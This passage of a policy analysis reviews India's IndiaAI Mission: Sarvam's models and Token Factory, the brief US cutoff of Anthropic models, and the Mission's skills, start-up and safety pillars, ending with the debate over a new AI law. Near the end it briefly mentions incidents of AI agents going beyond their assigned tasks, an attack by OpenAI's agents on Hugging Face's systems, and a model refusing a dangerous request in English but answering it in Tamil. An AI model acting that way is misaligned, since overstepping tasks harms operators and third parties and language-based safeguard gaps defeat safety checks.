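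Sarvam 105B does have an advantage in running costs. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its parameters for each token, about 10 billion of 106 billion. All the models of similar size that Artificial Analysis compared it with use more. The company charges ₹10 per million input tokens and ₹25 per million output tokens, or about 11 and 28 US cents, though these introductory prices last only until the end of 2026. Sarvam may therefore meet Krishnan's condition on price, though in April it did not meet it on performance.

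An unnamed official told Business Standard in November that some Indian models had reached up to 80% of the capacity of leading models. The official named no test, and the figure means little without one. For example, GPQA Diamond is scored out of 100, so Sarvam's 78.7 is at least 78.7% of the best model's score, but on the independent index, Sarvam 105B had about 35% of the top score.

Krishnan made his strongest claim on 12 June 2026, when he launched Varya, Avataar's video model. He called it an answer to people who say that Indians cannot build models, and said it showed that "India won't be second to anybody in an effort of this nature", according to The Pioneer's *India won't be second to anybody in developing AI models* (2026). Avataar's chief executive, Sravanth Aluru, said that the model generates video 27 times faster and 27 times more cheaply, partly because it takes four steps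 instead of 50, and that ₹100 buys 211 seconds. These company figures don't measure the quality of the videos. Krishnan may have meant that Indians can attempt anything others attempt, and Varya does support that. The claim would have been wrong if applied to Indian text models in June 2026.

General tests don't measure how well a model handles Indian languages, the quality Krishnan put first. Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity* reported that Mission-backed models beat leading foreign ones on some regional tests, especially in understanding documents. If that holds up, it supports his case better than any place on a world ranking. In August 2026, AI4Bharat, a research group at IIT Madras, and the company Josh Talks AI launched a service that could settle the question. It tests models on Indian languages, accents, documents and law, according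 to Rediff's *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts* (2026).

### When American access stopped

The argument about dependence was tested in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its new Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Krishnan raised the matter in Washington while attending a summit on technology supply chains. "We can't have abrupt cutoffs," he said on 25 June, according to ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026). He said American officials had explained how they would ensure that access "will not be an issue" for trusted partners.

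The order came on 12 June, the day he launched Varya, and the models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Though brief, the interruption showed that the risk Krishnan had described in January was real and that India was far from removing it. He went to ask for continued access because India wanted to use these models in public services and no Indian model could replace them. The assurance he brought back depends on whom the United States regards as a trusted partner, which Washington can reconsider.

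A domestic model can be useful in such a case without equaling the best American one, because a hospital or tax office that loses its supplier can manage for a while with something weaker. But an open-weight foreign model already running on Indian servers would also work, since its developer can't switch it off. Officials had debated this alternative before they launched the models pillar. In the longer term, though, a foreign company may stop releasing its new models openly, and India would then need people who know how to train their own.

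Krishnan's language became more precise after the Washington trip. Rediff's *Why India Needs Strategic Autonomy In AI Ecosystem* (2026) reported that on 4 August he called "strategic autonomy" a better term than "sovereign". He meant having enough capability at home in the important parts of AI, along with several trusted suppliers abroad. This is a more realistic aim than self-sufficiency for a country that trains its models on foreign GPUs. Other officials want to go further in sensitive areas, and told Business Standard in November that the government might ask critical departments to avoid foreign models altogether. That would guarantee Indian developers some customers and so weaken the pressure to compete, which Krishnan considers essential.

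### Chinese models on Sarvam's platform

In the week of 16 November 2026, Sarvam launched Token Factory, a service that lets businesses use many AI models without running their own computers. A customer connects once, chooses a model and pays by the token. The catalogue includes Sarvam 105B, Google's Gemma 4, and Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Business Standard's *Explained* (2026). All the models run on GPUs in India.

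Many people objected online that a company the state had supported to reduce India's dependence was now selling Chinese models. That same week, Sarvam's other co-founder, Vivek Raghavan, had warned against relying on foreign AI, as Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) reported.

The founders defended the service in a Bloomberg interview, which Business Standard published as *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026). Kumar said building models takes a lot of capital and selling tokens brings in revenue. Raghavan said private money had paid for all the chips behind Token Factory, and that the service keeps Indian users' data in the country. Kumar added on X that Sarvam had used the Mission's subsidised GPUs to train its 105B model.

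Krishnan defended Sarvam on 25 November, telling reporters that "we do not see any misuse" of the Mission's support, according to Webindia123's *Sarvam did not misuse IndiaAI Mission support over Chinese model row* (2026). He argued that the Mission had paid Sarvam to build models and that Sarvam had built them. The Mission was now supporting the company's work on a trillion-parameter model. He said that AI companies need a way to earn money and that several other start-ups had approached the ministry with similar services. He added that the government itself uses services built on open-weight models because they keep data in the country.

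If Sarvam's account is accurate, this is persuasive on the narrow question of misuse. Krishnan said that his conclusion rested on what Sarvam had told the ministry and on "the experience that people have", and he did not mention an audit. The Mission could check the claim fairly easily by comparing the GPUs it assigned to Sarvam with those that run Token Factory. Even if the chips are separate, though, a training subsidy leaves a company with more of its investors' money to spend on other hardware.

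Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan published their criticism the day before Krishnan spoke. They accept that Sarvam must answer for the capabilities that public support was meant to produce, but they blame government policy more than the company. In their view, committees give scarce computing power to a few chosen firms while researchers and smaller businesses struggle to get any. As a result, according to figures they cite from ThePrint, some researchers received a subsidy of ₹18. Krishnan's remarks about Sarvam don't address this complaint.

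They also weaken the argument about data, since keeping it on Indian servers protects it more from foreign governments and suppliers than from thieves. They report that criminal marketplaces now sell prompts and answers taken from companies that run AI models, at around $1,000 per terabyte, and that India has no mature security standard for such companies.

Token Factory fits Krishnan's idea of strategic autonomy reasonably well, since it offers models from three countries and no foreign company can cut off the ones already installed. The evidence is less encouraging on his condition that Indian models must compete. Sarvam says it already handles over 450 billion tokens a day on one DeepSeek model alone, while Kumar estimates that all of India uses "a few trillion" a day. Indian customers can choose Sarvam 105B on this platform as easily as a Chinese model, so Sarvam's sales will show which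 they prefer.

### AIKosh and the supply of data

The Mission required its model builders to use Indian datasets, so it also needed to make such data easier to find. This is the job of the datasets pillar, which gets less than 2% of the outlay. Its main product is AIKosh, a national online platform for datasets and models. The government's Press Information Bureau said in February 2026 that developers can use the platform's ready-made data and models instead of building everything from scratch. Sarvam has put its 30B and 105B models on both AIKosh and Hugging Face, the American site where most developers look for open models.

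Krishnan has said less about data than about GPUs or models. In January 2026 he described the task as ensuring enough high-quality datasets. Sarvam's account of training the two models shows why quality matters. When Sarvam collected examples to teach them how to respond, it found that most public datasets consisted largely of poor, repetitive and easy prompts, so a larger collection of the same material would not have helped much. It had to select the better ones and generate artificial examples to fill the gaps.

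AIKosh can be most useful for data that commercial sites mostly lack, such as public records and speech in less common languages. Hosting Sarvam's models makes little difference to developers, who can already get them elsewhere. The number of files or downloads would also be weak evidence that the pillar works. Better evidence would be a Mission-backed model that performs measurably better in an Indian language because its developers trained it on AIKosh data.

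## Applications, skills, start-up finance and safety

The other four pillars share ₹3,535 crore, about a third of the Mission's outlay. More than half of that is for start-up finance, and less than 1% is for safety.

### Applications

The Mission looks for useful AI tools through hackathons and challenges it runs with ministries and other institutions. Teams propose solutions, the Mission backs the most promising ones, and a public institution may then adopt the result. One call covering five fields drew 900 applications before it closed on 30 September 2024, according to the government's reply to the Rajya Sabha (2024). The Press Information Bureau reported that the Mission had approved 30 applications by July 2025.

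In August 2026 the government told Parliament that 11 national hackathons and challenges had led to 62 prototypes, and that public-sector institutions had deployed 20 solutions. *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* names neither the tools nor the institutions that use them, so "deployed" could mean a national service or a trial in one office. If the 20 solutions came from the 62 prototypes, about a third of the prototypes were deployed, which is a good rate for experimental software.

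The Mission launched one of the hackathons, CyberGuard AI, with the Indian Cybercrime Coordination Centre on 17 October 2024 and had received 263 responses by that December. A year later the Press Information Bureau cited it as an example of the pillar's work, but named no winning tool and no police force using one. There is clearer evidence of use for Bhashini, the government's translation and speech platform, which has more than a million downloads and over 450 active customers, but it dates from July 2022, before the Mission existed.

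Krishnan expects applications to be India's main strength. Citing studies he did not name, he told CSIS in December 2025 that consumers account for about 70% of AI use worldwide, mostly for personal tasks and entertainment, but only about 40% in India, where more people use it for productive work. As an example of Indian inventiveness, he described cameras on delivery riders' bikes that monitor road conditions. Such a system is cheap to build and doesn't need an Indian foundation model, which supports his view that start-ups can compete in applications without matching American spending.

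In July 2026, Krishnan said that companies around the world have been slow to put AI to use and that somebody has to fit it to their work. He wants India's global capability centres to do this, according to The Pioneer's *Skilling vital in India’s goal of becoming AI solutions capital* (2026). Multinational companies run more than 1,800 of these offices in India for engineering, research and business services. Krishnan expects AI to take over the centres' routine tasks while people move to higher-level ones, and he believes companies will still need people to introduce AI systems.

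That last belief is the weakest part of the argument, because better AI may need less human help to fit into a company's systems. The capability centres also belong to foreign companies, which usually own what their Indian staff produce. On 4 December 2026 Krishnan urged Indian start-ups to build their own robotics products rather than "merely contributing to innovations led elsewhere", IANS reported. Much of the work in the centres is that kind of contribution, which can create jobs in India without making the country a leader.

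### Skills

Krishnan told the same July audience that India's success would depend on how it reorients skills for AI, and called this "a critical element" in becoming the world's capital for AI solutions. He wanted universities and companies to redesign their training, and said the government was working with industry bodies on it. In the February 2025 interview with Outlook Business, he had already called skilling and retraining the most important response to AI's effect on jobs, and said the government didn't need to regulate AI purely to protect employment.

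The skills pillar mainly serves students, offering fellowships to 8,000 undergraduates, 5,000 postgraduates and 500 PhD researchers. In September 2025 the Mission opened the fellowships to fields outside engineering, including medicine, law and the liberal arts. By the end of 2025, 73 institutes were bringing in PhD students under the scheme.

Progress on the fellowships is hard to judge because officials often report targets as results. The Press Information Bureau wrote in December 2025 that the pillar provides support to all 13,500 students, then added that just over 200, or 1.5% of the total, had received fellowships by July. In May 2026 the government again gave the three targets as numbers of students it was already supporting. It may have caught up by then, but a count of fellowships paid would be much better evidence.

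The pillar also sets up data and AI laboratories in smaller cities, where students can take introductory courses. By the end of 2025, the Mission had opened 31 of a planned 570 with the National Institute of Electronics and Information Technology and industry partners. State governments had nominated 174 vocational institutes and polytechnics to host more. In August 2026, the government reported 58 approved AI centres of excellence, of which 22 had started in 13 states and territories.

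Most of the retraining takes place through FutureSkills PRIME, a separate but similarly named ministry programme for people who already work in information technology. By August 2025, more than 18.56 lakh people (1.86 million) had signed up and 3.37 lakh (337,000), or 18%, had completed a course. These totals cover courses in ten technologies, including AI.

The Mission's skills money goes mostly to people who have not started work, while Krishnan's argument is at least as much about people who are already working. A fellowship for an undergraduate does not help a 40-year-old programmer whose routine work is disappearing. The spending is compatible with his argument if companies pay to retrain their staff, but companies have little reason to retrain people they no longer need. At the July event, Krishnan said it was time to measure whether recent reforms had brought more capability centres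 to India. It would make sense to measure the skills pillar too, by counting how many people finished the training and how many now do work that uses it.

### Start-up finance

The start-up pillar's most visible programme is IndiaAI Startups Global, which began in March 2025 and helps ten Indian companies enter the European market. The Mission runs it with Station F, a start-up campus in Paris, and the business school HEC Paris. The programme helps the companies find customers and contacts but does not invest in them.

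The start-up finance pillar cannot have paid out much cash by the end of 2025. The whole Mission had spent about ₹276 crore by then, which is 14% of the pillar's allocation. Start-ups also get subsidised GPU hours, but these are funded under the computing pillar, and the government's expected stake in Sarvam comes from the same subsidy. Counting this support as start-up finance would make the start-up pillar look far more active than it is.

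Krishnan told CSIS that India has the world's third-largest start-up ecosystem. Outlook Business asked him why companies with advanced technology struggle to raise funds and find customers in India, and often move to the United States. He replied that India needed to attract more capital and was beginning to make progress. He also blamed Indian companies for avoiding risk and preferring services, which earn steady margins, to new products that may earn nothing.

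Krishnan suggested exploring funds that can wait a long time for a return, such as pension funds. Young AI companies do need patient investors, but he also said that pension funds suit projects with steady long-term returns, like infrastructure, and these companies don't offer such returns. A pension fund could still put a small share of its money into many start-ups through a venture fund, and accept that most will fail.

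TiE Delhi-NCR, a network of entrepreneurs, helped produce a survey that shows how serious the funding shortage is. It came out at the event where Krishnan spoke in December 2026. IANS reported that 95% of the deep-tech companies surveyed had tested their technology in the field or sold it commercially, yet 87% had no funding or had raised only pre-seed or seed money, the earliest kinds of investment. At least 82% were therefore in both groups. The survey covers more than AI, and a network of founders has an interest in showing that founders need money. Still, the finding suggests that many Indian companies can get a product working but then can't raise enough to expand.

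A second report cited by IANS found that 67% of technology start-ups founded during the decade were still active, and that more than 93% of those with at least one round of funding had survived. But investors choose the companies they think most likely to survive, so the difference doesn't show how much the money helped. A company can also survive for years while staying small.

The pillar is too small to close the gap by itself. Business Today's *India invested just $15 billion in AI against $757 billion in US* (2026) puts American investment at about 50 times India's, and the pillar's allocation is about $216 million at ₹90 to the dollar. It could do more by drawing in private investors or by addressing another complaint in the December survey, that successful government pilots have few ways to grow. Public bodies already use 20 of the Mission's applications. Larger orders for the ones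 that work would give their makers revenue and an established customer to point to when they seek investment.

### Safety projects and the Safety Institute

The Safe and Trusted AI pillar has ₹20.46 crore (about $2.3 million), a twelfth of the reported bill for Sarvam's computing. It funds research teams through open calls. By December 2024 the Mission had chosen eight projects on subjects such as removing bias from models and making them forget particular data. The Press Information Bureau (2025) reported in October that a second call had brought more than 400 proposals, from which a committee that included outside experts chose five. AI Spectrum India's *India selects five nationwide projects to strengthen safe and trusted AI* also describes the five projects.

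| Project | Purpose | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Saakshya | Detecting deepfakes (realistic fakes made with AI) | IIT Jodhpur and IIT Madras |
| AI Vishleshak | Detecting audio-visual deepfakes and forged signatures | IIT Mandi and the Himachal Pradesh forensic service |
| Voice deepfake detection | Spotting fake voices in real time | IIT Kharagpur |
| Gender-bias evaluation | Testing language models for farming | Digital Futures Lab and Karya |
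| Anvil | Security testing of language models and other generative AI | Globals ITES and IIIT Dharwad |

Three of the five concern deepfakes, a real problem in India but only a small part of AI safety. Anvil is the closest to the testing that safety institutes do elsewhere. If the 13 projects shared the pillar's entire budget equally, each would get about ₹1.6 crore, or $175,000. That can pay for a university team, but spending the whole budget on projects would leave nothing for a national institute.

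The government has nevertheless promised a safety institute. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), published on 31 January, described a hub-and-spoke design in which universities and companies join a central body and take on projects under the pillar. The Mission invited institutions to become partners that May. In March 2026 the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) wrote about the institute as though it were already operating. But in October, Sudeep Shrivastava, the Mission's chief operating officer, said that the Mission would add to its 13 safety projects once the government had formally set up the institute, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). Twenty months after the announcement, the institute was still mostly a set of research grants, and the number of projects had not grown for a year.

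At the same event, Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, said that India had "not been able to produce a single AI safety benchmark till date". A benchmark is a standard test for comparing models. The gender-bias project may produce one for a narrow field, but Vatsa's complaint matters because Indian models handle languages and social situations that foreign tests mostly ignore. For example, a model might refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in Tamil. Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) also argues that if India waits, other countries will decide what AI safety means for the developing world.

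The Mission could easily start by making a published safety test one of the milestones its model builders must reach to be paid. This would give the developers a strong reason to cooperate and would not require a new law.

### From voluntary compliance to a new law

When CSIS asked Krishnan about AI governance in December 2025, he pointed to existing law and did not mention the Safety Institute. He said the Information Technology Act and its rules could deal with deepfakes, and that a new data-protection law was coming into force over 18 months. He thought it was too early to legislate in other areas, and that India could learn from countries that had gone first. He put a lot of weight on voluntary compliance, citing the conduct of social media companies. He also said the government had "tried to move away from the emphasis on safety" in planning its February 2026 summit, which it wanted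 to be about human development.

This approach needs someone to check whether companies keep their promises, and a working safety institute would be the natural choice. The government also seems to have had limited confidence in social media companies. In February 2026 it ordered platforms to remove unlawful deepfakes and other AI-generated content within three hours of a request from a court or competent authority, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026).

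On 3 July 2026 Krishnan said that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation". Vaishnaw had made a similar suggestion in June. Krishnan said new rules under existing laws had been enough for the "initial concerns" about AI and cybersecurity, but the government now felt it might need to go further (Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*). He gave no date for a new law. Later in July he called for "a well-calibrated set of rules" that would not stifle innovation, and on 4 August he again raised the need to consider an AI law.

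His position changed less than these statements suggest. In December he had already said that the government would regulate if it had to, and over the next seven months he changed his view of the timing. As a further reason, he told the channel NDTV Profit, Prokerala's source, in July that even the United States, once the loudest opponent of AI regulation, was now restricting access to some of the most advanced models. The example is awkward because Krishnan had complained about the same restrictions in Washington in June. Those restrictions show that governments now treat advanced AI as dangerous, but they are a poor model for a law meant to protect users in India.

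Other officials have been less worried about India's own research. Unnamed ministry sources said in September that India had no reason to pause because "we are not at the frontier end of it", according to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026). They added that India had never necessarily meant to build frontier models, which is hard to reconcile with Krishnan's demand that Indian models compete worldwide. Indians also use foreign frontier models, whether or not India builds its own. The sources partly accepted this point, saying that companies must already report incidents in which AI agents go beyond their assigned tasks, and that the ministry was tightening the deadlines and required content of those reports.

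Shrivastava went further in October. He saw an urgent need for proper regulation, citing Anthropic's Mythos model and an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face's computer systems. He also wanted India to help write international rules instead of leaving them to the United States and China. The Delhi research centre NatStrat argues in *India's AI Gambit* that India can demand responsible behaviour from the leading companies because it supplies so many of their customers and workers, and so much of their data.

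The best argument against legislating early is still Krishnan's from December, that a law written before anyone understands the problem may hold back useful work and miss the real dangers. He hasn't abandoned it, and in July he said that keeping the law up with the technology was a challenge and would take time. A broad law would be hardest on small companies, which can least afford lawyers and compliance staff. A law confined to the most powerful models would mostly affect foreign companies, but India would then have to enforce it abroad. On the day he first called for separate legislation, Krishnan described a similar difficulty with virtual private networks, where many providers ignore India's registration system and serve Indian customers from other countries. Large AI companies would find it harder to ignore Indian law because they have far more Indian business to lose.

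The consultation paper that Vaishnaw promised in October was to propose a framework covering safety, security and skills, according to Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026). On 23 October he said that AI's risks now warranted a law, months after the government had said it did not need one covering all sectors (EconoTimes, *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks*, 2026). The ministry blamed the paper's delay on developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times. The delay gives opponents of early regulation a fair reason to doubt that a law could keep up with the technology, but it is also a reason to write a law that sets lasting duties, such as testing models and reporting incidents, and leaves the technical details to rules the ministry can change quickly.
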